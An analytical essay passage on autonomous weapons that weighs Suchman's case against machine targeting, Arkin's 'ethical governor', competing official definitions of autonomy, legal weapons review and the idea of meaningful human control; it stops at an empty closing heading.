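One objection is that machines have become good at some skills of this kind. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that a drone trained largely in simulation could beat human champions in races through a course of gates. The researchers did not specify the right response to each moment of the flight. But a racing drone gets clear feedback, since it either passes through the gate or hits it. A weapon gets no such feedback about whether it killed a farmer or a fighter, because its sensors give the same signal in both cases.

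### Software that meets its specification

Suchman also relies on the distinction she credits to Parnas between software that meets its specification and software that is reliable in use. Software can meet its specification and still fail in use because the specification doesn't fit the situation. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) gave practical reasons why reliability in use is so hard to achieve in war. He had just resigned from a panel advising the American missile-shield programme on computing. He was not a pacifist, and had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft.

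His point about targets bears most directly on autonomous weapons. Programmers who write software to aim and fire weapons must make assumptions about the enemy's weapons and targets. They use those assumptions to choose recognition algorithms, set how often the sensors take readings, and filter out noise. An enemy who can change some of the assumed characteristics on the day of battle can therefore cause subtle and fatal errors, even in a program that works exactly as specified.

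Parnas also described how military software becomes reliable in practice. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then flight tests that closely approximate battle. Bugs still turn up in combat, and programmers fix them on the spot. The services flew programmers to navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Programmers would have had no such opportunity to fix the missile shield, because it would have been used in a single short war.

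A false alarm in Greenland shows the same problem in a system that people did use. Smith (1985) recounts in *The Limits of Correctness* that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The radar had detected its own signals reflected by the rising moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith argues that the error occurred because every program works from a model of the world that leaves most of the world out. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program agrees with its model, but they have no theory of whether the model agrees with the world.

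*Computing for SDI* (1985), a reply to Parnas, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That may be true, but a perfect proof would have shown only that the Thule software met its specification, which did not require it to ignore radar echoes from the moon.

The comparison with the missile shield is weaker for small weapons. An army can fly a loitering munition hundreds of times on a test range and revise its software every month during a war. Suchman says such trial and error is impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences, which seems too strong for a cheap drone. Her objection still has force for human targets, because the most realistic trials take place among real civilians, and the army learns from a mistake only if someone later finds out who was killed.

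### A rifle near a checkpoint

Suppose an autonomous weapon guards a road in a country at war, and a man walks towards it carrying a rifle. A good image classifier, a program that sorts what a camera sees into categories, may report "person" and "rifle" with high confidence, but those labels don't establish whether the law permits an attack. Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian is essentially anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian.

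The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, parts of which some military lawyers reject, sets three conditions: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be specifically designed to support one side to the detriment of the other. Carrying a weapon does not by itself meet any of these conditions, so an image of an armed person is compatible with several legal answers.

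| Who the man is | Whether an attacker may target him | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy soldier out of uniform, on his way to attack the post | Yes | His companions, or how he reacts to a challenge |
| An enemy soldier who is giving himself up | No, once he clearly shows it | A shout, or the way he puts the rifle down |
| A farmer who carries a rifle against thieves | No | What people in that district normally carry |
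| A police officer walking home | No, unless the police belong to the armed forces | A call to the police station |
| A civilian about to shoot at the post for the enemy | Yes, while he is doing so | What he does in the next few seconds |

A soldier at the post can investigate by shouting, sending up a flare, asking the interpreter, or watching whether the people queuing at the barrier look frightened. She may also remember that the farmers bring their animals down on Thursdays. Nobody gave her a list of these facts to check. As at Thule, the deciding fact may be one that no designer would have thought to put on such a list.

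Designers could write a narrower rule, such as firing only if the man aims the rifle at the post. This would prevent many of the errors, but enemies who learned the rule would keep their rifles lowered until they were close. Suchman stresses that opponents in war work hard to discover and defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

Suchman also quotes Melissa Flagg, a Pentagon research official, who imagined a thoroughly tested robot that is in a battle zone, knows its mission and has lost its communications link. Flagg asked whether the robot should decide to fire. Suchman replies that in real fighting it is unclear where the battle zone is and who belongs to the enemy.

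The soldier may get it wrong. She is tired, the last man who walked up with a rifle killed her friend, and she has to decide before this one gets within range. Suchman accepts that judging who is a lawful target has become harder for people too, as fighters give up uniforms, communications networks bring more noise, and automation shortens the time to decide. Her opponents think this is the best reason to let machines make the judgement.

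### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the most developed case for machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He hypothesised that robots could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do, which he considered a low standard, though he did not claim that they could be perfectly ethical. He cited a survey done for the US Army in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines serving in Iraq agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

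He gave several reasons why a robot might do better. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first. It feels no anger or wish for revenge. People under stress often discard evidence that contradicts what they expected to see, which a robot doesn't do. It may have better sensors. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report any abuses they commit.

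The "ethical governor" is the part of Arkin's design that restrains the weapon. He named it after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine from running too fast. When the rest of the robot's software proposes an action, the governor checks it against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and obligations drawn from the mission's orders. It allows the weapon to fire only if the action breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. A further step estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and a firing position that would reduce it. In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery, because the rules put cemeteries off limits.

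The simulation already included the facts the governor needed, namely that the people were enemy fighters and that the place was a cemetery. At the checkpoint, a rule against attacking civilians would work only if another part of the system had established whether the man was a civilian. The governor applies rules to a situation that has already been described in their terms, and Suchman's objection is about the earlier step of describing it.

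Arkin's partial answer is the governor's default, which lets the robot hold fire whenever it is unsure. Since nobody dies if the robot is destroyed, it can let someone who might be a civilian come very close. This would follow the legal presumption in favour of civilian status more faithfully than many soldiers do. It would also make the weapon much less useful, because an enemy without a uniform could walk past it, and an army under pressure would be tempted to let it fire with less certainty. Arkin favoured narrow uses, such as clearing buildings and countering snipers, and supported a moratorium until researchers had shown that the machines performed well enough. He opposed a permanent ban because the technology might save lives.

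### Judging by results

Several lawyers have generalised Arkin's point into a test. They hold that the law regulates what happens to people, and that an attacker who reaches the right answer need not have understood the situation. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, link this position to the law of war's practical aim of reducing suffering. They report that some scholars would call autonomous weapons lawful, or even legally required in certain conditions, if the weapons complied with the law at least as well as people do and someone remained accountable.

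This is a serious challenge to Suchman, because her first premise describes how people follow rules. A chess program wins without understanding the game as a grandmaster does. If a weapon hit fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same circumstances, its lack of situational awareness in her sense would be a weak reason to use soldiers instead.

Comparing a weapon's error rate with a soldier's is difficult. A low average may hide a group of people whom the weapon nearly always misidentifies, such as hunters or women in an unfamiliar kind of dress. A software fault can also recur wherever the army has installed the software, whereas a soldier's mistake is confined to one checkpoint. Results from one war may not hold in the next, when the enemy dresses and moves differently. A commander also needs grounds for the particular attack at the moment of launching it. An average measured elsewhere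 helps only if the present situation resembles the test conditions, and the commander, rather than the weapon, then needs the situational awareness to judge whether it does.

The test is still possible. After a strike by either soldiers or machines, investigators can establish who was killed, because they have time and witnesses that nobody had at the checkpoint. Arkin's side needs that kind of evidence, and an army that doesn't investigate its own strikes cannot supply it.

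### Whether learning removes the need for rules

Suchman's second premise looks most vulnerable to machine learning, because a learned classifier doesn't need a definition of its categories. Engineers show it many labelled pictures of trucks and other things, and adjust it until it labels new pictures correctly, even though no engineer could write down what makes something look like a truck. People recognise trucks without a definition too. If "civilian" were a category of this sort, the lack of a definition in the treaties wouldn't matter.

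Suchman anticipated the objection in a footnote, where she replied that learning algorithms still depend on "specified data formats rather than open-ended horizons of input". She means that designers decide beforehand what kind of information the system will receive, whereas a person may find any kind of information relevant. She repeated the reply in her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, changing only "specified data formats" to "datasets".

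Taken literally, the version of the reply about formats is out of date. Current models accept images, speech and ordinary text together, so a designer no longer has to reduce a situation to a few fixed measurements. Soldiers also rely on a fixed set of sensors, their eyes and ears. The reply is stronger as a point about relevance. The officers at Thule had the same radar data as the machine, but they were helped by a piece of political news that nobody had connected with radar. A general model might make such a connection if it had the news, but somebody would still have to arrange access to it. A small munition that has lost its communications link will have only the information it carried at launch.

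Machine learning also moves the problem of defining a combatant into the labelling of training data. Someone has to label which people in the training pictures were combatants, and that usually can't be determined from the picture. If analysts label people by how they move and whom they meet, the classifier will reproduce the analysts' assumptions. Suchman points to American "signature strikes", in which analysts compared people's behaviour with patterns they associated with terrorists. She calls this stereotyping in advance and says it was discredited because it was unreliable. A learning algorithm could apply the same stereotype much more consistently.

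So the second premise is false if it means that programmers must write out every condition by hand. It is much more plausible if it means that designers must decide what will count as a lawful target before they know the situation, by choosing the sensors, training examples, labels and threshold for firing.

### Recognising an object and judging a person's status

In 2016 Suchman saw no empirical evidence of progress towards the awareness that distinction requires. Machines have since become much better at finding and following objects, which is one part of the task. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. In these attacks a pilot typically picks the target, and the software keeps the drone on it when jamming cuts the link. In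 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers on Russian airfields with drones, and said that some drones that lost their signal had continued under software control.

A bomber on a military airfield is close to the ideal case for an autonomous weapon. Its shape identifies its type, its type makes it a military objective, and it can't surrender. Recognising it therefore settles most of the legal question of distinction, although possible harm to people nearby may still raise a question of proportionality. The shape of a man with a rifle, however, doesn't show whether he is a fighter or a farmer. A more accurate weapon would hit him more often, but its accuracy has no bearing on whether it was lawful to attack him.

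Evidence about legal status is much thinner, and writers on both sides tend to rely on assumptions. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Suchman repeated that no research had shown machines matching humans at discrimination. She cited a 2008 article by the roboticist Noel Sharkey for the claim that the task appears computationally intractable, but that article was published before learned classifiers transformed image recognition. Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could comply with the law as well as people do, and take no position on whether they can.

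Language models weaken one part of Suchman's argument, since they can apply a vague legal rule to a written description of an incident without anyone having turned the rule into code. But whoever wrote the description has already decided which facts to mention. If it reads "A farmer carrying a rifle for protection approaches a checkpoint", the model is told who the person is and why they are armed, which the soldier had to work out. A fair test would give people and machines the same raw recordings of past incidents, including misleading ones, and compare their answers with what investigators later established. If the machines did well, that would be strong evidence against Suchman. Without such results, her demand that proponents prove their case remains reasonable, but her claim that the problem is unsolvable goes further than the evidence.

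### An objection that would survive perfect compliance

Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. Few lawyers dispute the starting point of their argument, which is that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, so a soldier with an enemy in her sights may always decide not to fire.

They illustrate this with an episode from the Spanish Civil War that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him. He didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a fascist. Walzer collected several such stories, and the law would have allowed the killing in each.

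If the story is read as a case for compassion, Arkin's survey is a problem, because soldiers also bring hatred and fear to the battlefield. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this problem by valuing the choice itself, whatever the soldier's motive, even a whim. They think that a person's ability to refuse keeps war from becoming a fixed sequence of events, and they connect this with human dignity. They say an autonomous weapon would carry out the sequence. Armies that relied on such weapons might also use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, whereas human armies have used only some of it.

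They allow two exceptions. If the weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the loss of choice. Engineers might also build weapons that sometimes spare lawful targets, which would weaken the argument from the law's permissive structure. However, they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

The second exception is more damaging than they admit. A commander could spare many people whom the law would let her kill by forbidding the weapon to attack anyone who is unarmed or running away, so restraint doesn't require a machine that imitates Orwell. This is also a human choice to use less force than the law permits, though she makes it earlier and for a whole class of people at once.

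Shany and Shereshevsky want a human operator to be able to intervene while the weapon is engaging its target. They therefore need to show why the choice must come so late, and this is the weakest step in their argument. They say that for decision-support systems a "formal ability to choose" is enough, even if the operator nearly always accepts what the software recommends. An operator who approves a set of coordinates without seeing the person there has that formal ability, but so does a commander who decides whether to launch an autonomous weapon. If a formal choice is enough, it is hard to see why the operator's should count and the commander's should not.

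Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the operator decides about a particular target, while the commander doesn't know whom the weapon will find. This difference is real, but it matters only if the operator can learn something about the person that might change the decision. Orwell could see the man holding up his trousers, but an artillery crew firing at a map reference can't see whom it will hit, and few people think artillery is unlawful for that reason. To explain what is lost when nobody chooses the particular target, Shany and Shereshevsky would have to require more than a formal choice by giving the operator enough information and time to find a reason not to fire. Many of the systems they accept might then fail their test as well.

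## How definitions of autonomy decide what the law covers

If states agree on rules for autonomous weapons, the rules will apply only to weapons that fit the definition in the text. Official definitions differ widely, and a government's preferred definition often reflects which weapons it wants to keep.

### The official definitions

In 2012 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Participants in the international debate have widely used this wording, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the word "human". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word was dropped but that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is much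 the same.

Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator is watching and can override it. This makes a ship's close-in gun an autonomous weapon. Mines would seem to qualify too, but the directive that sets out this definition doesn't apply to them.

The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, one by one or as a "specific target group". Such a group can be a particular flotilla of enemy ships but not a type of ship. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as an operator decides which targets or groups to engage.

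President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 to account for rapid changes in AI's capabilities, according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about the risks of revising it quickly in a letter to the defence secretary. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure. No public sign of a new version had appeared by late November, so the 2023 wording seems to still apply.

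The ICRC's definition, which it still uses, covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, quotes a version in which "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and "attack" includes neutralising or damaging it as well as destroying it. Cottier infers that automatic systems aren't autonomous weapons if their programming makes their action totally predictable. That doesn't follow from the ICRC's wording, which covers a mine as well as a drone that learns, and it brings back a requirement of sophistication that the ICRC had left out.

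The British defence ministry once used a much narrower definition. In doctrine from 2011 and again in 2017, it reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent. *Double elevation* (2020) quotes the ministry's 2017 statement that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". If "fully autonomous" required that kind of understanding, every other country could have said the same about its own arsenal. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments. The ministry has since abandoned it, and in 2024 the government said it did not intend to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons.

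China's criteria are also very narrow. In a 2018 working paper it listed five characteristics: enough payload to kill, no human intervention or control during the whole task, no way to stop the device once it has started, indiscriminate effect, and an ability to learn that takes the device beyond what people expected. In 2022 it called only weapons with all five characteristics "unacceptable", and other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control. Few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that attacked regardless of the target, so a ban on this class would require armies to give up almost nothing. The Signal reports that China has called for a treaty against using autonomous weapons, though not against producing them.

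The GGE has moved towards a broad definition. Its draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. A system still meets this definition if an operator has set the parameters of the target, so a weapon can't be excluded because people told it what to look for.

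The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's later presentation. Another United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the adoption, the chair called the paragraph on the weapons a "working characterization" framed in terms of capability. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text and that it was not yet public, so the adopted wording may differ from the December draft. China could accept a broad characterisation without giving up its narrow view of what to prohibit, because the consensus did not settle which of these weapons to ban.

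States also spent a decade arguing about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a disarmament group's record of the talks, lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that insisted on keeping it. The December draft keeps the word but removes most of its effect, because it still covers a weapon that can be used to injure people or damage objects without killing anyone.

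### The missile and the drone

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile flew the second half of a test without communicating and hit a freighter, one of three ships. Under the American definition, whether it acted as an autonomous weapon depends on what the bomber's crew had selected. If the crew had picked out those three ships as a "specific target group", the missile could choose among them and still be semi-autonomous. It would also be semi-autonomous if the crew had chosen the freighter and the missile only had to recognise it. But if the crew had sent it to attack any ship of a certain type in that stretch of sea, it would have been an autonomous weapon. The public can't tell which of these happened, because the missile's method of selecting targets is classified.

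The missile's hardware and software could be identical in all three cases. The Pentagon's category therefore depends partly on how a crew uses the weapon, which fits Suchman and Weber's view that autonomy belongs to an arrangement of people and machines. The directive also counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous when crews rely on tactics to "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in half an hour, so on a long flight the ships in view may not be the ones the crew chose, but the missile is still classed as semi-autonomous.

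The main source on the Kargu-2 in Libya is the March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which mentioned the missing data link. The panel called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The "or" makes it unclear which weapon struck whom.

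The panel did not document a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or report that a drone doing so had killed anyone. The date The Signal gives for the attack, 27 March 2020, is the day the government in Tripoli announced an offensive. STM, the Turkish manufacturer, later said that the drone attacks only when an operator orders it to. The company has an interest in saying so, but the panel did not explain how it knew which mode the forces in Tripoli had used.

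The missing data link doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because soldiers can choose a target, launch a homing missile at it and then lose contact. The panel called the drone's capability "fire, forget and find", which suggests that the drone would search for a target after launch, but a description of what it could do doesn't establish what it did in an attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) says more generally that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

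| Definition | Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Semi-autonomous if the crew chose the ship or the group of ships; autonomous if it searches for a type of ship | Autonomous if it can find and attack targets by itself |
| ICRC | Autonomous if it selects the ship, arguably even from a group the crew chose | Autonomous if it can select and attack without an operator |
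| GGE draft (December 2025) | Covered if it can identify, select and engage a ship without an operator | Covered if it has the reported mode, whatever happened in Libya |
| UK (abandoned) | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| China's five characteristics | Outside: no evidence that it learns unexpected functions or attacks regardless of target | Outside, for the same reasons |

The American and ICRC definitions are similarly worded but may classify the same missile attack differently. If a crew chooses a group of three ships and the missile picks one, the Pentagon can say that a person selected the target group, while the ICRC can say that the missile selected the target. A treaty that used the word "select" without defining it would let each side keep its own reading.

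The GGE's focus on capability makes the uncertainty about Libya less important for classification. If the Kargu-2 can attack without an operator, the draft covers it even if soldiers have only flown it manually. This might make inspection easier, because inspectors could examine the drone without reconstructing a battle. But a manufacturer can change a drone's capabilities with a software update, so inspectors would need to know which version it was running.

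Official assurances are hard to assess for similar reasons. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The United States has defensive guns and missiles that select and engage targets under supervision. The statement can still be true if those systems don't count as AI, but a reader who doesn't know this could easily conclude that the American military has no autonomous weapons.

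### Defining weapons by the lack of human control

Some proposals include human control in the definition itself. Cottier's report recommends that states recognise a prohibited class of fully autonomous weapons that select and kill targets "without any meaningful human control", and that they regulate partially autonomous ones. Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and any autonomous weapon that targets people.

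This approach addresses what most people object to, which is a lack of human control rather than sophisticated software. It would also last longer than a definition tied to one technology, and negotiators wouldn't have to agree on a theory of autonomy. It would prohibit a crude munition that nobody can recall from a crowded town, but not a sophisticated one that an operator directs throughout.

Cottier describes a proposal by a group of European states to treat as unlawful any weapon operating "completely outside any human control and a responsible chain of command". This would cover hardly any weapons, because someone in a chain of command has normally decided to launch them. If the proposal instead required "meaningful" human control, it might also cover weapons that armies already have, depending on what "meaningful" requires.

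Control also varies from one use to the next. A navy might have meaningful control over a missile in the open ocean but not in a strait full of ferries, so a customs officer could not tell by examining the missile whether it was prohibited. This is a practical problem for a treaty that bans production or export. A ban on weapons that no one could ever control would avoid the problem but cover much less. A rule against using weapons without meaningful control would cover more, but outsiders would struggle to verify compliance.

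### A threshold or a matter of degree

Engineers usually think of autonomy as a matter of degree. *Understanding Weapon Autonomy* (2020), a chapter of a book on the law of armed conflict, treats autonomy as a form of control over a machine that comes in degrees, and argues that it changes the operator's connection to the machine but does not end it. On this view, looking for the point at which a weapon becomes autonomous makes little sense.

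The case for a threshold is that a person either chose the particular target, such as a specific lorry, or left that choice to a machine. Courts and export officials also need to know whether a rule applies, and they couldn't decide that from a description such as "rather autonomous".

But the threshold isn't sharp. Suppose an officer sends a munition to attack one tank that she can see, then a column of six tanks, then any tank in the column's valley that afternoon, and then any tank of that model in the country. She plainly chooses the target in the first case but not in the last. The American directive reasonably draws the line somewhere between attacking the column and attacking any tank of that model, but one could argue either way about the valley.

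The two views are compatible if the definition sets the treaty's scope and separate rules set the limits. Traffic law, for example, covers every car, but sets speed limits for some roads and bans cars from others. A treaty could similarly use a low threshold to decide which weapons it covers, then impose limits that get stricter as a weapon's freedom in time, space and choice of target increases. According to Reaching Critical Will, several delegations at the GGE in September 2025 stressed that including a system in the characterisation doesn't prohibit it. France wanted the characterisation to stay "wide reaching" for this reason.

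A government that expects the weapons covered by a definition to be banned will still fight for a narrow one. The review conference of November 2026 did not decide whether they would be. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president told reporters that the next two years of work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Until delegates know what the definition will be used for, they have reason to treat the working characterisation as provisional.

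### Whether the weapon is a tool or an agent

The definitions also reflect a disagreement about what kind of thing an autonomous weapon is. If it is a tool, like a rifle, the rules on using weapons already govern it, but if it takes over part of the soldier's role, rules written for soldiers may no longer work as intended. In 2019 the states in the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, including one against anthropomorphising the technology, but they still disagree about what new law, if any, the technology requires.

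A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, whose contributors don't speak for the organisation, gives a strong argument for the tool view. People write the software that determines when the weapon attacks, including any procedure by which it learns. The software therefore carries out a human decision process, and an army deciding whether to use it is choosing between making a decision live and specifying it beforehand. An operator may still pick each target, or make a broader, "policy-like" decision and leave individual targets to the software.

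The post concludes that legal duties apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other weapon. These duties will sometimes require a person to take a direct part throughout the attack, but in other cases a well-tested system may satisfy the law with nobody watching. The post considers control meaningful if human and technical measures together ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law.

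The American military's *Law of War Manual* supports this by noting that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. The weapon therefore doesn't have to understand distinction, but its user must respect it, for instance by sending the weapon only where everything that matches its target profile is a warship. This answers part of Suchman's 2016 argument well, but it doesn't help with the man at the checkpoint, because nobody established his status before the weapon encountered him.

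Proponents of the tool view have more trouble explaining whose control the software represents. Protocol I places many of its duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". A programmer who wrote the recognition software five years before the war did neither. The commander who launches the weapon does decide on the attack, but she may have only a rough idea of how the software works. Combining the programmer's knowledge of the software with the commander's knowledge of the battlefield and calling the result "human control" conceals the fact that no one person may understand what the weapon is about to do. One reader of the blog post raised a similar doubt, asking whether a programmer's choice of software architecture corresponds to the judgement that a particular object is a military objective.

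Supporters of a separate legal requirement of control don't have to claim that the weapon is an agent. The ICRC insists that people make the decision to attack, and it still wants new rules. States banned anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty, and CCW protocols restrict other mines and prohibit blinding lasers, although neither mines nor lasers make decisions. So even if an autonomous weapon is a tool, existing law may not be adequate for it.

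The best argument for requiring human control is that there is a gap in Protocol I, which was written in the 1970s. It sets out what attackers must check and when they must call off an attack, but it doesn't require that they have enough time and information to do this, since the people choosing targets would normally have had some chance to examine them. Once software can choose the target, an army can remove that chance and still claim to have done everything feasible in the circumstances it created. A rule requiring control would stop the army from creating those circumstances.

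Cottier adds that weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, so people must endorse it. *Double elevation* goes further, arguing that if lawyers ask only whether a weapon is compatible with the rules, they may come to treat judgement as something an algorithm can supply, and the law ends up assisting mechanisation. It finds a call to ban "killer robots" no more helpful. It defends a law of war that relies on situated judgement, including emotion and imagination. This is an attractive account of what good soldiers do, but a military lawyer would struggle to turn it into a test that a weapon passes or fails.

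The tool school can reply that a fixed requirement of human control might lead to more deaths if the person made worse decisions than the software. The blog post allows that arguments about dignity, or about making war too easy, may justify some minimum of human involvement. It argues that people should defend such a minimum openly on those grounds, rather than as necessary for keeping the weapon under control. This seems fair, and it puts the burden on campaigners to say which of their reasons would still apply if the weapons performed well.

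### Whether existing law already requires control

According to Cottier's report, international law already prohibits weapons that kill without any meaningful human control, because they can never comply with humanitarian law and human rights law. On the tool view, the law requires only as much human involvement as is needed to comply in each case.

No article of Protocol I mentions human control. The best argument for an implied requirement rests on the duties to verify a target and to call off an unlawful attack, since nobody can do either without some control over the weapon. But the duty to verify extends only to what is feasible, and a gun crew may lawfully fire a shell that it can't call back. The rules therefore seem to require human judgement before every attack, but live control over the weapon only where that is feasible and would make a difference, which is considerably less than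 most campaigners want.

There is a case for writing the prohibition on this class of weapon into a treaty even if Cottier is right that it already exists. A treaty would change little if states acknowledged the prohibition, but many governments don't accept his interpretation, and a disputed rule gives commanders poor guidance. The report itself proposes an international convention as the long-term goal.

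### What a legal review would have to check

However states define autonomy, Article 36 of Protocol I already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For those that need senior approval, lawyers do a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile therefore needs a legal review even if it is semi-autonomous.

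Legal reviewers have traditionally looked at the weapon itself, for example whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. They could leave the choice of target to the commander. When software makes part of that choice, reviewers have to examine how it does so before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

On the tool view, the reviewer must establish where, when and against what the weapon can operate lawfully, and approve it within those limits. The reviewer might approve an anti-ship missile for open water but not for a busy strait, and would need test results from conditions like those crews will face, including enemy attempts to deceive the missile.

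Weapons that learn make legal review harder. In reply to a reader, the blogger said that developers would have to restrict what a weapon could learn and verify the learning software in advance. He or she left open whether lawyers must review each significant new behaviour or the learning process itself. Reviewing each behaviour could be impossibly slow if the weapon changes during a campaign. Reviewing only the process is quicker, but lawyers would be approving behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

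If the law separately required human control, the reviewer would also have to examine what the operator will know about the target area, how long the operator has to intervene, and whether training and orders make intervention realistic. A weapon could do very well in tests and still fail the review because its users could not foresee what it would strike. Lawyers would have to repeat the review when an army changed its tactics or cut the number of operators, even if the weapon stayed the same. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be simpler to apply in one respect, since the lawyer could begin with the target profile. The ICRC urged such a ban again in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

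In both kinds of review, governments assess their own weapons without an outside check, usually in secret, and only a minority are known to do so systematically. Libya was one of the first two states to join Protocol I, so its government was formally required to review the Kargu-2 when it acquired the drone. Turkey, where STM makes the drone, has never joined. Neither country has published the result of any review.

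## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. A month earlier, a defence minister, Lord Astor, had promised parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in its 2011 doctrine the defence ministry had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and had considered this legal if the system properly assessed the rules of IHL. The promise and the doctrine are compatible if setting a weapon's mission counts as controlling it. Article 36 replied that nobody envisages a weapon operating without a person setting some parameters of its mission, so on that reading the promise ruled out nothing. The group added the word "meaningful" to call for more human control than that.

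Meaningful human control requires more than having a person in the loop. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for CCW delegates, describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, without any other information. This person is in the loop, because the weapon can't fire without them, but they plainly lack meaningful control. A wire could replace them and the weapon would hit the same targets. Although they can stop an attack, they know nothing that could give them a reason to.

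In its April 2013 paper, the group proposed three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects, and why the system has suggested a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The person at the button clearly meets only the second requirement.

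### Why the demand concerns individual attacks

Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks" because many legal duties, including proportionality and precautions, apply to each attack. *Key elements of meaningful human control*, its 2016 background paper, argues that these duties presuppose a person judging a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. On this view, a machine may carry out an attack but may not begin another until a person has made a new judgement.

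An attack can include several strikes on several objects, and the group worries that autonomous weapons will tempt armies to define "attack" more broadly. If a commander could treat a week of hunting for targets across a province as one attack, she would have to make only one legal judgement, about the overall result. The operation might seem acceptable overall even if many of its strikes would be unlawful by themselves, so civilians would lose protection without any change in the rules.

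Unlike Suchman's testimony at the same CCW meeting, this argument doesn't depend on what machines can do. Its weakness is that IHL doesn't define how large an attack may be, as Article 36 acknowledges. A commander might reasonably treat a group of fighting vehicles as one objective if they are in a bounded area that she knows well. This becomes unreasonable at some point as the vehicles spread out over ground she knows less well, but the law doesn't specify that point. The demand for control over each attack therefore means little without limits on the attack's area and duration.

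### What each proposal demands

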